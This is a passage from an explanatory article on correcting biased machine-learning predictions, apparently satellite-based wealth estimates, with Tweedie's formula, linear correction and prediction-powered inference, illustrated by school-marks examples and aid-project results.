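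For the hospitals discussed earlier, the measured results had a variance of 2 and the noise had a variance of 1. The slope of log p at z is then −z/2, and Tweedie's formula gives z − z/2 = z/2, the Bayes estimate. The formula also works when the true values don't follow a bell curve.

Pettersson and colleagues assume that a prediction is k times the outcome plus noise u. They apply Tweedie's formula to the prediction and divide the result by k. In the school example, u has a variance of 23, so the formula moves a prediction 12 marks above the mean to 4.3 above it, and dividing by 0.36 gives 12 again. The prediction doesn't change because the method estimates the average outcome among pupils with that prediction, and a calibrated prediction already is that average.

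For group comparisons, they therefore use separate densities for the treated and untreated cases. This changes individual values but can't improve on the linear correction's estimate of the effect. Within each group, the slope of log p averages zero because the density is zero at both ends, so the group's average corrected value is its average prediction divided by k.

Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1 in their tests to isolate the contribution of Tweedie's formula. With k at 1, the printed formula would leave the estimated effects unchanged, but their results did change, so they must have calculated something else. They may have used a different model given in an appendix, in which the outcome is the prediction plus noise. Under that model, Tweedie's formula describes the shrinkage itself, and the correction has to subtract the slope term. For the pupil with a prediction of 62, that gives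 62 + 64 × 12/36 = 83, the same as dividing by 0.36. If they did this, their Tweedie correction is a version of the linear correction that allows for curved relationships.

#### Results

They first simulated studies with 51 true effects between −2 and 2. The features used for prediction depended only on the outcome, which is when dividing by the slope is right. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimated effects and their slope against the true effects, which should be 1.

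| Method | Mean absolute error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.535 |
| Training penalty for errors in any fifth of outcomes | 0.37 | 0.641 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10 percent measured | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Linear correction | 0.05 | 1.008 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.04 | 0.995 |

The predictions had an average R² of about 0.5, so the uncorrected slope of 0.535 is close to the theoretical value. The training penalty, which Ratledge and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalizes a model for its largest average error in any fifth of the outcomes. On the real survey data, it gave an outcome slope of 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

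The amount of correction needed is different in the real data. For 29 combinations of funder and type of aid, Pettersson and colleagues compared average wealth in regions that had received such projects with average wealth in other regions, using first surveyed and then predicted wealth. Donors choose where to work, so these differences may not be effects of the aid, but comparing the two sets of results shows whether predictions can replace surveys.

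The uncorrected predictions did well, with a slope of 0.958 for the predicted differences against the surveyed ones and a mean absolute error of 0.69 points. For Chinese-funded health projects, for example, the difference was 19.7 points in the surveys and 19.4 in the predictions. The Tweedie correction raised the slope to 0.998 and lowered the error to 0.57 points.

So the differences shrank by about 4 percent, far less than the 21 percent implied by the outcome slope of 0.79. This is probably because rich and poor regions look different from space in ways the model detects, while most of its errors are specific to individual villages and cancel in the averages. This case resembles the second row of the table for the two school districts. Dividing by 0.79 would have turned the slope of 0.958 into 1.21, and doing the same to the paper's 29 uncorrected estimates would have raised their mean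 absolute error from 0.69 to about 3 points.

A correction factor estimated on individual cases can overcorrect comparisons between regions. For estimates of average wealth by region, the slope was 0.83 without correction and 0.90 with the Tweedie correction, which also cut the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99.

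### Measuring a small sample

Someone who can measure a few outcomes in the new study doesn't need to assume how the variable of interest relates to the predictions. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average as

average prediction for the unmeasured cases − average of (prediction − outcome) for the measured cases.

The second term measures the predictions' error in the group under study and removes it.

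Suppose the researcher comparing two school districts has predictions for 1,000 pupils in each and gets the real marks of another 100 in each. The predictions differ by 1.8 marks between the districts. In the measured samples, the predictions understate the difference by 3.2 marks on average, so the corrected difference is 5. The method would also give 5 on average in the other two cases, where the predictions differ by 5 marks or not at all.

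The predictions make the estimate more precise than the measured marks alone. For one district, the estimated average has a variance of about

36/1000 + 64/100 = 0.68,

compared with 100/100 = 1 from the measured marks alone. This is as good as measuring about 148 pupils instead of 100. Most of the variance comes from the 64, the MSE of the predictions, so the method works best with the predictions that have the smallest squared error. Stretching them first would do harm. Outcome-calibrated predictions have a variance of 278 and an MSE of 178, which would give 278/1000 + 178/100 = 2.06, worse than ignoring the predictions altogether.

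The measured cases must be a random sample of the group, and the model must not have trained on them. If the researcher obtained marks only from schools that volunteered, the second term would describe the error only in those schools. The method also needs enough measurements. In the comparisons of aid projects, Pettersson and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference with 10 percent of the outcomes measured had a mean absolute error of 0.73 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected predictions. With larger measured samples, it did better than the Tweedie correction. They note that such surveys cost millions of dollars and that cuts to the US aid agency that coordinated them make new ones unlikely.
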